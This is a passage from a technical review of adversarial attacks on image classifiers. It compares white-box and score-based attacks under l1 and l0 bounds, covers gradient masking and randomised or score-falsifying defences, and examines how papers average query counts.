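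On undefended networks, where an attack used its perturbation budget seemed to matter little. One likely reason is that so many perturbations fool these networks that even a poor allocation often works. Far fewer perturbations fool an adversarially trained network, so a poor allocation is more likely to fail.

Choosing a better loss for the white-box attack changes little on the four l2-trained CIFAR-10 networks in the table, where targeted APGD leaves accuracy at most 1.8 points lower than the cross-entropy version. On all five l2 networks, the full AutoAttack ensemble leaves the same accuracy as targeted APGD alone, so Square Attack didn't fool any of them on an image that targeted APGD had missed. On MNIST networks trained against l-infinity perturbations, however, misleading gradients make PGD the weaker l2 attack.

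### The l1 norm and the limits of pixel values

An l1 bound of 12 lets an attacker turn 12 colour values from 0 to 1, or change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about one level out of 255. Because each value must stay between 0 and 1, the best step moves the value with the largest gradient to its limit, then the next largest, until the total change reaches 12. Without those limits, the best step would put the whole change on the value with the largest gradient. A random value can move by half the range on average, so for random images the best step changes about 25 values.

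*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) showed that earlier l1 versions of PGD left part of the budget unused because they first shrank the step to fit the l1 bound and then clipped the pixel values. For example, suppose two pixel values are 0.8 and 0.5, the bound is 1, and a step would raise them by 1.0 and 0.4. Fitting the bound first reduces the changes to 0.8 and 0.2. Clipping then cuts the first change to 0.2, because a pixel value cannot exceed 1, so the total change is 0.4. Applying both limits together gives changes of 0.2 and 0.4, a total of 0.6.

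Their l1-APGD applies both limits exactly. It starts by changing a fifth of all values at each step and later changes fewer. For the first 60% of its steps, it uses larger bounds, first three times and then twice the real one.

Croce and Hein also adapted Square Attack to the l1 norm. Their version makes each square change three times as large and then fits the result to both limits, which concentrates the perturbation on fewer values. They ran l1-APGD for 100 steps and Square Attack for 5,000 queries on 12 CIFAR-10 networks with 1,000 images. The table shows four of the networks.

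| Network trained against | Clean | Square Attack | l1-APGD | Gap | Per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 87.1 | 71.8 | 61.3 | 12.1 | 59 |
| l1, l2 and l-infinity | 82.1 | 63.5 | 49.7 | 16.8 | 57 |
| l2 (Engstrom's) | 91.5 | 52.7 | 30.2 | 24.6 | 63 |
| l-infinity (Engstrom's) | 88.7 | 28.0 | 8.0 | 22.5 | 75 |

l1-APGD had a higher success rate than Square Attack on 11 of the 12 networks. The gap ranged from 10 to 26 percentage points, with a median of 22. On these networks, Square Attack fooled between 47% and 75% as many images as l1-APGD, with a median of 64%. Square Attack did better on the remaining network, which masks its gradients.

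On what is probably the same network from Engstrom, the bell-curve difference between Square Attack and the white-box attack, APGD, is 0.63 under l1 and 0.50 under l2, so by this measure Square Attack is at least as far behind under l1. Its results seem closer to APGD's under l1, but the l1 bound also puts many more images within reach. APGD succeeds on 67% of images at the l1 bound and 23% at the l2 bound. Because the network was trained against l2 perturbations, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the norm.

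The l1 gap varies considerably depending on which two attacks are compared. SLIDE, an older l1 version of PGD, left the l1-trained network with 66.6% accuracy. Comparing Square Attack with SLIDE instead of l1-APGD would halve its deficit on that network to 6 points, though Square Attack still trailed SLIDE on all 11 networks. The older Pointwise Attack, which also has no access to gradients, fooled Engstrom's l2-trained network on only 22% of images, compared with Square Attack's 42%. Using it instead of Square Attack would widen the gap to l1-APGD on that network from 25 points to 45.

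Croce and Hein also built an l1 version of AutoAttack. Adding both FAB and Square Attack to two versions of l1-APGD, each run with five restarts, fooled at most three more images in 1,000 on any of the 11 networks they tested.

### Counting the changed pixels

The l0 norm, which isn't strictly a norm in the mathematical sense, counts how many pixels change, regardless of how much each one changes. An attack with a bound of 50 may change 50 pixels of an ImageNet photograph, about 0.1% of the total, to any colour. The changes are visible, but the subject of the photograph is still easy to recognise.

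Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, attack this problem by random search:

1. Pick 50 pixels at random and give each one an extreme colour, with every colour channel at 0 or 1.
2. Replace some of the chosen pixels with others, and give the new ones random extreme colours.
3. Query the network, and keep the new set if the margin loss falls.
4. Repeat, replacing fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on.

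They compared this score-based attack with PGD₀, a version of PGD for the l0 norm that two of them had developed earlier. On ImageNet, the networks were undefended, and the attacks could change at most 50 pixels per image. On CIFAR-10, the networks had adversarial training against l2 or l1 perturbations, and the attacks could change at most 24 of the 1,024 pixels in each image. The table shows robust accuracy, calculated from the error rates in the paper.

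| Attack | VGG-16, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ImageNet | l2-trained, CIFAR-10 | l1-trained, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀, white-box | 13.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% | 27.3% |
| PGD₀ with estimated gradients | 38.6% | 48.2% | – | – |
| Sparse-RS | 1.8% | 4.2% | 14.3% | 19.0% |

Sparse-RS beat the white-box attack on all four networks, leaving robust accuracy 8 to 17 points lower, and its lead in success rate was even larger. The ImageNet results come from 500 images with 10,000 queries per image, and the leads of 11 and 15 points on that dataset are much too large to be due to chance.

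Sparse-RS still did best when changes were counted by colour value rather than by pixel, so that completely changing one pixel counted as three changes, but its lead on ImageNet was small. PDPGD, the best white-box attack in that test, left 10.4% accuracy on VGG-16 and 12.8% on ResNet-50, while Sparse-RS left 7.2% and 11.2%. The difference on ResNet-50 is only eight images. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, Sparse-RS led the best white-box attack by about 10 points.

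Croce and colleagues attribute the failure of projected gradients to the shape of the allowed set. If an attack may change at most 50 pixels and has already changed 50, a small step usually changes another, which breaks the bound. The projection then keeps the 50 largest changes and restores every other pixel. Suppose instead that the bound is one pixel, and the attack has already changed pixel A by 0.5. A step that changes pixel B by 0.1 has no lasting effect, because the projection restores B. This happens at every step, so the change to B never grows large enough to replace the change to A, even if B would be the better choice. Large steps reduce this problem, but the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and may be a poor guide to what happens when a pixel turns completely white.

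Random search doesn't have this difficulty because it can swap A for B in one move and measure the effect of the full change. An ImageNet image has more than 10¹⁷⁰ possible sets of 50 pixels, but random search needs to try only a tiny fraction of them. With a bound of 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled VGG-16 on every image with a median of 25 queries.

Access to gradients still helps PGD₀ under the l0 norm. When it had to estimate the gradient from scores, accuracy under attack was 26 points higher for VGG-16 and 29 points higher for ResNet-50. Sparse-RS, which also uses only scores, still outperformed PGD₀ with the true gradient because its search is better suited to the l0 norm.

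## Tests on models that hide gradients or scores

Under the l0 norm, PGD did worse than random search even though its gradients were useful. On some other models, the gradients may be zero or may not guide PGD toward adversarial examples, although these exist well within the bound. This gradient masking can make PGD much weaker than an attack that uses only the scores. Other models still have adversarial examples but disturb their scores, so score-based attacks fail and PGD does much better.

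### How a model loses its gradient

Cross-entropy gradients can vanish through rounding when a network's outputs are very large. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD at a bound of 0.031 on the original network and again after dividing its outputs by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original network, nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling the outputs alone gave a much more accurate result.

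On a rugged loss surface, the gradient is correct, but PGD follows it to the nearest small peak and gets stuck there, while much higher points lie elsewhere within the bound. Each random starting point may lead to a different peak, so PGD improves a lot with many restarts.

Thresholds are a third cause, because their slope is zero almost everywhere. Suppose a network's first layer treats pixels below 0.5 as black and pixels above it as white. Raising a pixel from 0.1 to 0.2 then changes nothing, so the gradient for that pixel is zero and gives PGD no direction to move it in. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.6 might change the network's answer, and an attack that tries large changes and reads the scores can detect this. Adversarial training on MNIST encourages something like a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a threshold at 0.5 removes perturbations of up to 0.3 from them.

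### Nine MNIST networks

In their 2020 evaluation, Croce and Hein attacked nine MNIST networks with an l-infinity bound of 0.3. Of AutoAttack's four components, Square Attack, with 5,000 queries, lowered accuracy the most on eight networks and tied for the most on the ninth. The table shows accuracies in percent. The last column is the success-rate gap between Square Attack and the better of the two APGD versions.

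| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Square Attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang's, certified | 98.38 | 95.32 | 94.88 | 93.97 | −0.9 |
| Gowal's | 98.34 | 94.79 | 93.93 | 92.88 | −1.1 |
| TRADES | 99.48 | 93.60 | 93.58 | 92.97 | −0.6 |
| Ding's | 98.95 | 94.58 | 94.62 | 91.42 | −3.2 |
| Atzmon's | 99.35 | 99.10 | 94.16 | 90.86 | −3.3 |
| Mądry's | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 88.56 | −2.0 |
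| Jang's | 98.47 | 94.05 | 93.56 | 88.00 | −5.6 |
| Wong's | 98.50 | 86.68 | 86.34 | 83.07 | −3.3 |
| Taghanaki's | 98.86 | 30.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

The gaps are large in relative terms, but small in percentage points because most of these networks resist nearly every attack. Square Attack fooled Jang's network on 1,047 of the 10,000 test images, while targeted APGD fooled it on 491. On each of the nine networks, the three white-box attacks together added fewer than 20 images to Square Attack's successes, which is the reverse of the usual pattern on CIFAR-10.

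The certificate for Zhang's network means that no attack could have beaten Square Attack's result there by more than 0.65 points.

White-box attacks can do better on MNIST with much more effort. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack 50 times per image, with up to 20,000 queries per run, and compared the results with the best published white-box attacks. Square Attack left Mądry's network with 88.25% accuracy, slightly above the white-box record of 88.13%. It left the TRADES network with 92.58%, a new record, compared with 93.33% for the best white-box attack. Many teams had attacked these two networks with no limit on computing time, so the white-box figures are a far stronger baseline than an ordinary PGD run.

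Nor does every score-based attack share this advantage. SignHunter had trailed PGD with restarts on Mądry's formerly secret MNIST network.

### A much larger lead under the l2 norm

Mądry's MNIST network was trained to resist l-infinity perturbations, but Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked it under the l2 norm. Each score-based attack had 10,000 queries per image, and Square Attack ran only once. The table shows robust accuracy.

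| l2 bound | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 starts | PGD, 100 starts | Bandits | SimBA | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.4% | 59.8% | 80.1% | 87.6% | 95.9% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 51.3% | 36.0% | 32.4% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 29.8% | 12.7% | 12.5% | 58.1% | 93.8% | 0.6% |

Assuming a clean accuracy of 98.53%, as in Croce and Hein's test, Square Attack's success rate is higher than that of PGD with 100 starts by 44 percentage points at a bound of 2.0, 34 at 2.5 and 12 at 3.0. The gap narrows because Square Attack already succeeds on almost all the images, so it has little room to improve as the bound grows.

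In the table, PGD with 100 starts leaves 12.7% accuracy at a perturbation bound of 3.0, and Square Attack reaches the same accuracy at a bound between 2.0 and 2.5. PGD therefore needs a perturbation roughly 1.2 to 1.5 times as large.

Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute PGD's failure to gradient masking, which Tramèr and Boneh had described earlier. Thresholds on pixel values would explain the masking well. An l2 bound of 2.5 lets an attacker change 39 pixels by 0.4 each, which could push them across a threshold that no l-infinity perturbation of 0.3 can reach. The gradient does little to help PGD find those pixels, because it describes tiny changes that leave them on the same side of the threshold.

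SignHunter does poorly because it spreads its change evenly across the pixels. At a bound of 2.5, it moves each pixel by only 0.09, and this network learned to resist changes of 0.3.

### Post-averaging and logit pairing

Post-averaging is a defence that classifies a set of random points on spheres around the image and averages the results. Its original evaluation used PGD. At an l-infinity bound of 8/255, accuracy under PGD was 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and 76.1% on ImageNet, where the clean accuracy was 77.3%. Under Square Attack, accuracy fell to 15.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. Among ImageNet images that the model classified correctly without an attack, PGD's success rate was about 98 points lower than Square Attack's.

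In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained networks to give similar raw outputs, or logits, to an image and its adversarial counterpart. They reported that this raised ImageNet accuracy under PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also proposed two methods that take less computation and need no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of different unaltered images similar, and logit squeezing penalises large logits.

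Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that the two faster methods, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, made it harder for PGD to maximize the loss but did not make the networks robust. They needed up to 10,000 restarts per image to show this. They also found that the original method, adversarial logit pairing, was not drastically better than adversarial training alone.

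Andriushchenko and colleagues later ran Square Attack on the same networks, once per image, with up to 20,000 queries per run. The perturbation bounds were 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. PGD used 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. The table again shows robust accuracy.

| Network | PGD, one run | PGD, restarts | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pairing, MNIST | 62.4% | 4.1% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
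| Squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 5.0% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| Clean pairing, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

Square Attack beats a single PGD run on all four networks but loses to PGD with restarts on three of them. The gradients on these networks are poor but still usable, and enough random starts make up for their poor quality. Square Attack gets similar results in one run.

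*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) defends squeezing, reporting that accuracy on a squeezed CIFAR-10 network stopped falling after nine PGD restarts and that an attack with no bound reduced it to zero, as it should when the gradients work. Neither check is conclusive, because a step size or loss poorly suited to the network will fail on every restart, and an unbounded attack can succeed on a loss surface where a bounded one gets stuck. Still, this network was also trained on images with added noise, so it may have been more robust than the ones Mosbach's group attacked.

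*Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) retested such methods with both versions of APGD and five restarts. It found them too weak against strong attacks when used alone, but comparable to strong defences when combined with adversarial training.

### What it means when the score-based attack wins

An attacker with full access to a model can always run a score-based attack, so a white-box test that does worse than one has missed adversarial examples that the score-based attack found. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner proposed this result as a warning sign of masked gradients in 2018, and Carlini and colleagues included it in their 2019 guidelines for testing defences.

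Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results show how well the rule works. The table gives the robust accuracy (%) of five networks on which APGD with cross-entropy did badly.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | APGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang's, without adversarial training | 89.48 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Atzmon's | 79.67 | 47.99 | 41.16 | 40.22 |
| Xiao's | 39.99 | 20.44 | 32.34 | 18.50 |
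| Wang and Zhang's | 59.09 | 64.22 | 33.61 | 29.35 |
| Kim and Wang's | 56.64 | 61.30 | 35.93 | 34.22 |

Square Attack beats cross-entropy APGD on the first three networks, so the rule correctly flags the white-box test as unreliable. A better loss fixes the test on Pang's and Atzmon's networks, but changing the loss helps much less on Xiao's network, whose output jumps abruptly. FAB, the other gradient attack in the ensemble, did not fool Xiao's network on any image.

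The rule does not flag the last two networks, where cross-entropy APGD beats Square Attack but overestimates robust accuracy by 22 to 30 points. It also misses two more of the 11 networks on which cross-entropy APGD failed. When a white-box attack beats a score-based one, both may still be weak.

When a score-based attack beats PGD, the model's gradients may not be the cause. Under the l0 norm, the cause was PGD's projection step. A lead of a few images, such as Parsimonious's eight-image lead on CIFAR-10, can also be due to chance.

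A model can be robust even if a test of it is faulty. Square Attack beat the gradient attacks on Mądry's MNIST network, but the network still classified 88.5% of images correctly under the full ensemble of attacks.

AutoAttack's automatic warning, which relies partly on this rule, can't help when Square Attack misses the same adversarial examples that the gradient-based attacks miss, as it did on the MeanSparse networks.

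### SPSA as a check on PGD

SPSA compares scores at points some distance apart, so it can find adversarial examples that PGD misses when gradients are masked. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues used SPSA, along with adapted gradient attacks, to retest four defences and an adversarially trained network. They limited perturbations to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in the earlier kind of test | New attack | Accuracy under it |
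|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | SPSA | 10% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | Gradients over random resizings | 1% |
| Denoising network | ImageNet | 75% | PGD through the whole model | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

The earlier tests of the first four defences used adversarial examples made on an undefended network or another substitute. The drops therefore show how weak those tests were, not how much better SPSA is than PGD.

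A gradient attack can be impractical against a defence such as PixelDefend, which changes each pixel by up to 16 levels before classification to make the image more probable under a generative model. This takes many optimisation steps, and the gradient vanishes when backpropagated through them. SPSA avoids this problem because it needs only the output of the whole procedure. SPSA was so slow here that Uesato's group could test only 100 images, so the 10% figure is rough.

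The denoiser is an ordinary neural network placed in front of the classifier, and it does not mask gradients. PGD broke the combination when the group attacked both parts together. A defence can therefore look strong in a transfer test even if it does not mask its gradients.

Adversarial training was the only one of the five to pass. The model's accuracy was 4 points higher under SPSA than under PGD, and SPSA found adversarial examples that PGD had missed for only 0.2% of the images. This is good evidence that PGD missed few adversarial examples that finite probes could find.

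SPSA needs a very large number of queries to be a fair test. Uesato's group used 8,192 probe directions per step, with two queries per direction and up to 100 steps, which allows about 1.6 million queries per image. On an undefended ImageNet network, a version with 8,192 directions left none of 100 images correctly classified, but one with 256 directions and up to 300 steps left 29%, which would have made the network look partly robust.

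Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues ran the same check in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) on UAT++, a form of adversarial training that also uses unlabelled images. SPSA with 8,192 directions and 40 steps reduced the accuracy of their strongest CIFAR-10 network to 64.9%, while PGD with 200 steps and 20 restarts reduced it to 61.1%. Because the two attacks usually reached similar losses and SPSA rarely did better, the researchers concluded that the network was not masking its gradients.

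A third attack, a form of PGD that targets each wrong class in turn, complicates that conclusion because it lowered accuracy to 56.3%. Ordinary PGD had therefore missed successful attacks on almost 5% of the test images. On some of these, its final loss varied from one restart to the next, which the paper interprets as evidence of masking on those images. SPSA had not revealed the problem because it fooled the model on even fewer images than ordinary PGD did.

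The check is even weaker on large images. Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, used SPSA on three adversarially trained ImageNet networks, with a bound of 16/255 and a randomly chosen target class. With 4,096 directions and 100 steps, SPSA produced the target class on about 2% of 1,000 images. PGD produced it on at least 3.8% of test images with ten steps and at least 25% with 1,000 steps. Zoran's group counts the SPSA result as further evidence against gradient masking, but an attack that does worse than ten steps of PGD would probably miss most of the weaknesses that a masked gradient hid.

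### Randomised defences

Some models add randomness to their predictions, so the same image gets slightly different scores each time. This is a serious problem for random search attacks such as Square Attack. If one score happens to be much too low, real improvements can't beat it, so the attack rejects them and stalls.

Averaging reduces the problem but uses more queries. When Croce and Hein tested randomised defences, they averaged 20 readings at each step of Square Attack and cut the attack to 1,000 steps, which still allowed up to 20,000 queries. For APGD, they averaged 20 gradients at each step. The table shows two of the CIFAR-10 models, with accuracies in percent.

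| Model | Bound | Clean | Square Attack | APGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's noisy ensemble | 8/255 | 82.39 | 78.61 | 48.81 | 45.56 | 36.2 |
| JEM-0 | 8/255 | 92.82 | 73.12 | 7.19 | 6.36 | 71.0 |
| JEM-0 | 4/255 | 92.82 | 89.52 | 42.98 | 42.55 | 50.1 |

Square Attack fools Wang's ensemble on fewer than 5% of the images the ensemble first classified correctly, while APGD fools it on 41%. This gap is several times the usual one on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Square Attack ran for only a fifth of its normal number of steps, which may explain part of the gap.

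The gap is even larger on JEM-0, a classifier that is also a generative model. Tested with Square Attack alone, it appears to have 73% robust accuracy at 8/255, but the true figure is at most 6.4%. Randomness can't explain this gap. Croce and Hein found that the model's random component had little influence, so they used the ordinary versions of both attacks with five restarts. They give no reason for Square Attack's failure.

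### Defences that falsify the scores

Several newer defences target score-based attacks directly. One, AAA ("adversarial attack on attackers"), changes the logits so that the loss an attacker computes rises and falls like a sine wave. An attack that only follows decreasing loss then gets stuck in a dip. On an otherwise undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a perturbation bound of 0.05, AAA cut Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 45.8%.

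*Random Logit Scaling*, published in July 2026, describes a simple way around this. After ten steps without progress, the attacker tries to raise the loss instead, then switches back after another ten failures, which gets the attack past the false peaks. The success rate rose to 81.4%, but successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average instead of 115.

The same paper introduces a defence of its own, which multiplies all the logits by a random number m, drawn afresh for each query:

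z′ = m · z, with m uniform between a and b

If pᵢ and pⱼ are the probabilities of two classes, scaling turns their ratio into

p′ᵢ / p′ⱼ = ( pᵢ / pⱼ )ᵐ

Because m is positive, a ratio above 1 stays above 1. The classes therefore keep their order, and the model's predictions and accuracy do not change. But the reported lead of the correct class varies widely from query to query.

Suppose the random multiplier m ranges from 0.5 to 1,000 and the correct class leads by 4. If an early query draws m = 2, the attacker records a lead of 8. A later change might cut the true lead to 1, but the attacker will see a value below 8 only if m is below 8, which happens less than 1% of the time. Square Attack would therefore reject nearly every such improvement.

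The table shows success rates for five attacks at a bound of 0.05, with a budget of 10,000 queries and m between 0.5 and 1,000.

| Attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, undefended | With scaling | ResNet-50, ImageNet, undefended | With scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.5% | 73.0% | 99.3% | 56.9% |
| ZO-signSGD | 94.6% | 65.4% | 79.2% | 48.5% |
| Square Attack | 100% | 43.1% | 100% | 48.5% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 17.9% | 100% | 21.4% |
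| Bandits | 100% | 1.6% | 99.6% | 27.5% |

NES and ZO-signSGD probably hold up best because they combine dozens of queries in every step, which averages out some of the noise. Bandits takes a step after every two queries and does worst on CIFAR-10. A larger bound also helps the attacker. With a bound of 0.1, Square Attack's success rate on the defended ResNet-18 is 85.5%.

The paper reports no white-box test, but its results show that an attacker with full access could succeed 100% of the time. Square Attack fooled the undefended ResNet-18 on every image that the network had classified correctly. Scaling doesn't change the predicted class, so those adversarial images also fool the defended model, and the attacker could find them by switching the scaling off. The defence therefore creates a 57-point gap in success rate without making the network any more robust.

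The paper tests an adaptive score-based attack that submits each image k times and averages the results. For m between 0.5 and 1,000, the averaged lead has a typical error of about 58% divided by √k, or 18% for k = 10 and 6% for k = 100. Square Attack succeeded on 36.3% of images without averaging, 42.5% with k = 10, 75.7% with k = 25 and 73.2% with k = 100. The jump between k = 10 and k = 25 is larger than the small fall in noise would suggest, but the tests used different numbers of images, and other settings may also have changed.

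More queries barely help ordinary Square Attack. In one test, its success rate rose only from 44.5% with 1,000 queries to 46.2% with 10,000. The paper interprets this slow growth as genuine robustness to the attack. But the curve would look the same if the attack had stalled on a falsely good best score, and averaging recovers many of the missing successes.

Attackers may not need to average. The defended model returns scaled logits, and the DLR loss does not depend on their scale, so Square Attack with this loss would get the same value whatever m was, using one query per step. The paper does not test this attack.

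## How query counts are reported and averaged

An attack can have a low average query count even when a defence stops it on most images. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) tested score-based attacks on a ResNet-50 with the ComDefend defence, which compresses and reconstructs each image before classification. Square Attack needed 57 queries on average and SignHunter needed 208, but these averages cover only successful attacks. Square Attack succeeded on 36.1% of images and SignHunter on 87.6%. If every failure counts as the full budget of 10,000 queries, the averages become about 6,400 for Square Attack and 1,400 for SignHunter.

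### The usual measures

Let Tᵢ be the number of queries an attack needs on image i, Q the query budget, N the number of images, and f the share of images on which the attack fails. Papers summarise the same runs in several ways:

- the success mean, q = ( Σ Tᵢ over the successes ) / (number of successes), which most papers simply call "average queries"
- the success median, which half of the successful attacks did not exceed
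- the common-image mean, which averages Tᵢ only over images that every attack fools, or that the weakest attack fools
- the charged mean, which covers all images and counts each failure as Q: ( Σ min(Tᵢ, Q) ) / N = (1 − f) · q + f · Q
- the success curve, F(b) = the share of images with Tᵢ ≤ b, for every budget b up to Q

The success curve is enough to compute every other measure in the list except the common-image mean, which requires results for each image. For example, the charged mean is the area between the curve and the 100% line, from zero queries to Q.

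Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly calculated that SignHunter used 2.5 times fewer queries than its rivals. They compared charged means, which include failed attacks and can differ greatly from success means, which leave them out. In their l2 test on CIFAR-10, SignHunter had a success mean of 692 queries and failed on 21% of images, so its charged mean is about 2,650, four fifths of which comes from the failures.

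### One test, four ratios

In the CIFAR-10 test by Moon and colleagues, each attack could use up to 20,000 queries per image. Parsimonious succeeded on 48.0% of images, Bandits on 38.6% and NES on 29.5%.

| Attack | Success mean | Success median | Mean on images NES fooled | Charged mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 2,872 | 900 | 2,872 | 14,900 |
| Bandits | 1,877 | 459 | 520 | 13,000 |
| Parsimonious | 1,261 | 356 | 247 | 11,000 |
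| Ratio of Bandits to Parsimonious | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The success mean makes Parsimonious look slower than it is, because Parsimonious fooled more images than Bandits did and the additional ones were probably hard. Moon and colleagues consider the mean on the images that NES fooled fairer, because fooling a difficult image just before the budget runs out should not worsen an attack's average. On those images, Bandits needs more than twice as many queries as Parsimonious.

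But that comparison covers at most 295 of the 1,000 images. It does not count Parsimonious's success on at least 185 other images where NES failed. It also depends on which attacks are tested, since adding a weaker one would shrink the common set and change every attack's average.

The charged mean includes every image, but here it barely measures speed. Failures account for about 94% of the charged queries for both Bandits and Parsimonious, so the ratio of their charged means, 1.2, is nearly the same as the ratio of their failure rates, 61.4% to 52.0%.

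When failures are rare, including them in the average can widen the difference between attacks instead. In Moon's ImageNet test at a bound of 0.05, Bandits' mean query count is 1.4 times that of Parsimonious when only successful attacks are counted, and 1.7 times when failures are included. Bandits failed on 5.1% of images and Parsimonious on 1.5%, and each failure adds 10,000 queries to the total.

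### Averages that reverse the ranking

The choice of images to average over can also change which attack appears to need fewer queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack, SimBA and Bandits on undefended ImageNet networks under the l2 norm. The table gives mean query counts for Square Attack and SimBA, first over the images on which each attack succeeded and then over those on which all three succeeded.

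| Network | Square Attack, own successes | SimBA, own successes | Square Attack, common images | SimBA, common images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 1,100 | 651 | 352 | 647 |
| ResNet-50 | 616 | 582 | 287 | 563 |
| VGG-16 | 377 | 452 | 217 | 421 |

Averaged over each attack's own successes on Inception v3, SimBA needs about 40% fewer queries than Square Attack, but on the images where both succeed it needs 1.8 times as many. The comparison reverses because SimBA failed on 35.5% of images and Square Attack on only 7.1%, so Square Attack's average includes many images that SimBA's leaves out. SimBA's average is nearly the same on both sets of images, so the shared successes are probably most of its successes. If they are all of them, Square Attack's other successes took about 2,800 queries on average, eight times its average on the shared ones. When failures are counted at the full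 query budget, Square Attack again needs fewer queries, averaging about 1,700 to SimBA's 4,000.

Ma and colleagues published mean query counts both for successful attacks alone and for all attacks in the same runs, which is unusual. In a targeted l2 attack on an undefended DenseNet-121, with images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, successful attacks took an average of 2,595 queries for Square Attack and 2,650 for SignHunter. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries raised the averages to 4,809 for Square Attack and 3,731 for SignHunter. SignHunter's overall average was lower because it succeeded on 85.3% of images, compared with 70.1% for Square Attack.

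A more extreme case comes from their untargeted test on the same network, where one attack simply followed the gradient of a surrogate network and succeeded on 25.6% of images. It averaged 399 queries on the images where it succeeded, the second lowest of nine attacks. When each failure was counted as 10,000 queries, its average over all images was 7,542, the highest of the nine.

A median query count over all images, including failures, is harder to distort but can become uninformative. In Ma's targeted attacks on one ResNeXt-101 network, Square Attack succeeded on 49.3% of images and the surrogate-gradient attack on 3.5%. Both attacks failed on more than half of the images, so both have a median of 10,000, the value Ma assigned to every failure.

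### The unknown cost of a failed run

When an attack uses its full budget of Q queries without success, we know only that it needs more than Q queries on that image, if it can succeed at all. The charged mean counts Q queries for that image, so it is a lower bound on the average number of queries the attack would need to succeed on every image. The success mean leaves out the images where the attack failed, which tend to be the hardest.

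Reducing the budget lowers the mean query count over successful attacks, because the successes that needed the most queries become failures. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (2019) compares attacks at a budget of 200 queries, where this mean cannot exceed 200. Its own attack had a higher success rate than Parsimonious and used 80% fewer queries on average. A budget of 200 barely allows Parsimonious to test each of its 192 starting blocks once. At budgets above 1,000 queries, Parsimonious and Bandits both did better than the new attack.

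SimBA's failed runs instead stall at the l2 bound, where more queries would not help. Counting each of these runs as 10,000 queries therefore includes thousands that could not have changed the result.

### Expected running time and data profiles

Researchers in derivative-free optimisation, who minimise functions without using gradients, have dealt with the same problem for longer. In *COCO*, a guide to measuring performance on an optimisation benchmark, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) argue for counting the function evaluations needed to reach a target. For an attack, an evaluation is a query and the target is a misclassified image. A separate paper on the benchmark platform, also titled *COCO* (2016), treats the running time of a failed run as undefined but at least as large as the number of evaluations it used.

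One common summary is the expected running time, or ERT:

ERT = ( Σ min(Tᵢ, Q) ) / (number of successes) = q + Q · f / (1 − f)

The expected running time (ERT) is the total number of queries, including those in failed runs, divided by the number of successes. *Switching between Numerical Black-box Optimization Algorithms with Warm-starting Policies* (2022) states that this measure assumes the user restarts the algorithm after every failure. In Moon's CIFAR-10 test, the ERT is about 22,900 queries for Parsimonious, 33,700 for Bandits and 50,700 for NES.

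The assumption is reasonable for many runs of a randomised algorithm on one problem, where each restart has the same chance of success. In attack papers, each attack usually runs once on each of many images, and some images are much harder to attack than others. *Automated Algorithm Selection on Continuous Black-Box Problems* (2017) calls it "very questionable" to compute the ERT from different problem instances and recommends at least five to ten runs on each.

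Suppose an attack always fools half of the images after 100 queries and never fools the other half. With a limit of 10,000 queries per image, the pooled ERT is 10,100 queries, although no image takes anywhere near that many to fool. The figure is the average number of queries needed by an attacker who will accept any misclassified image and moves to a new random one after each failure. It is nearly useless to someone who needs to fool the network on one particular photograph.

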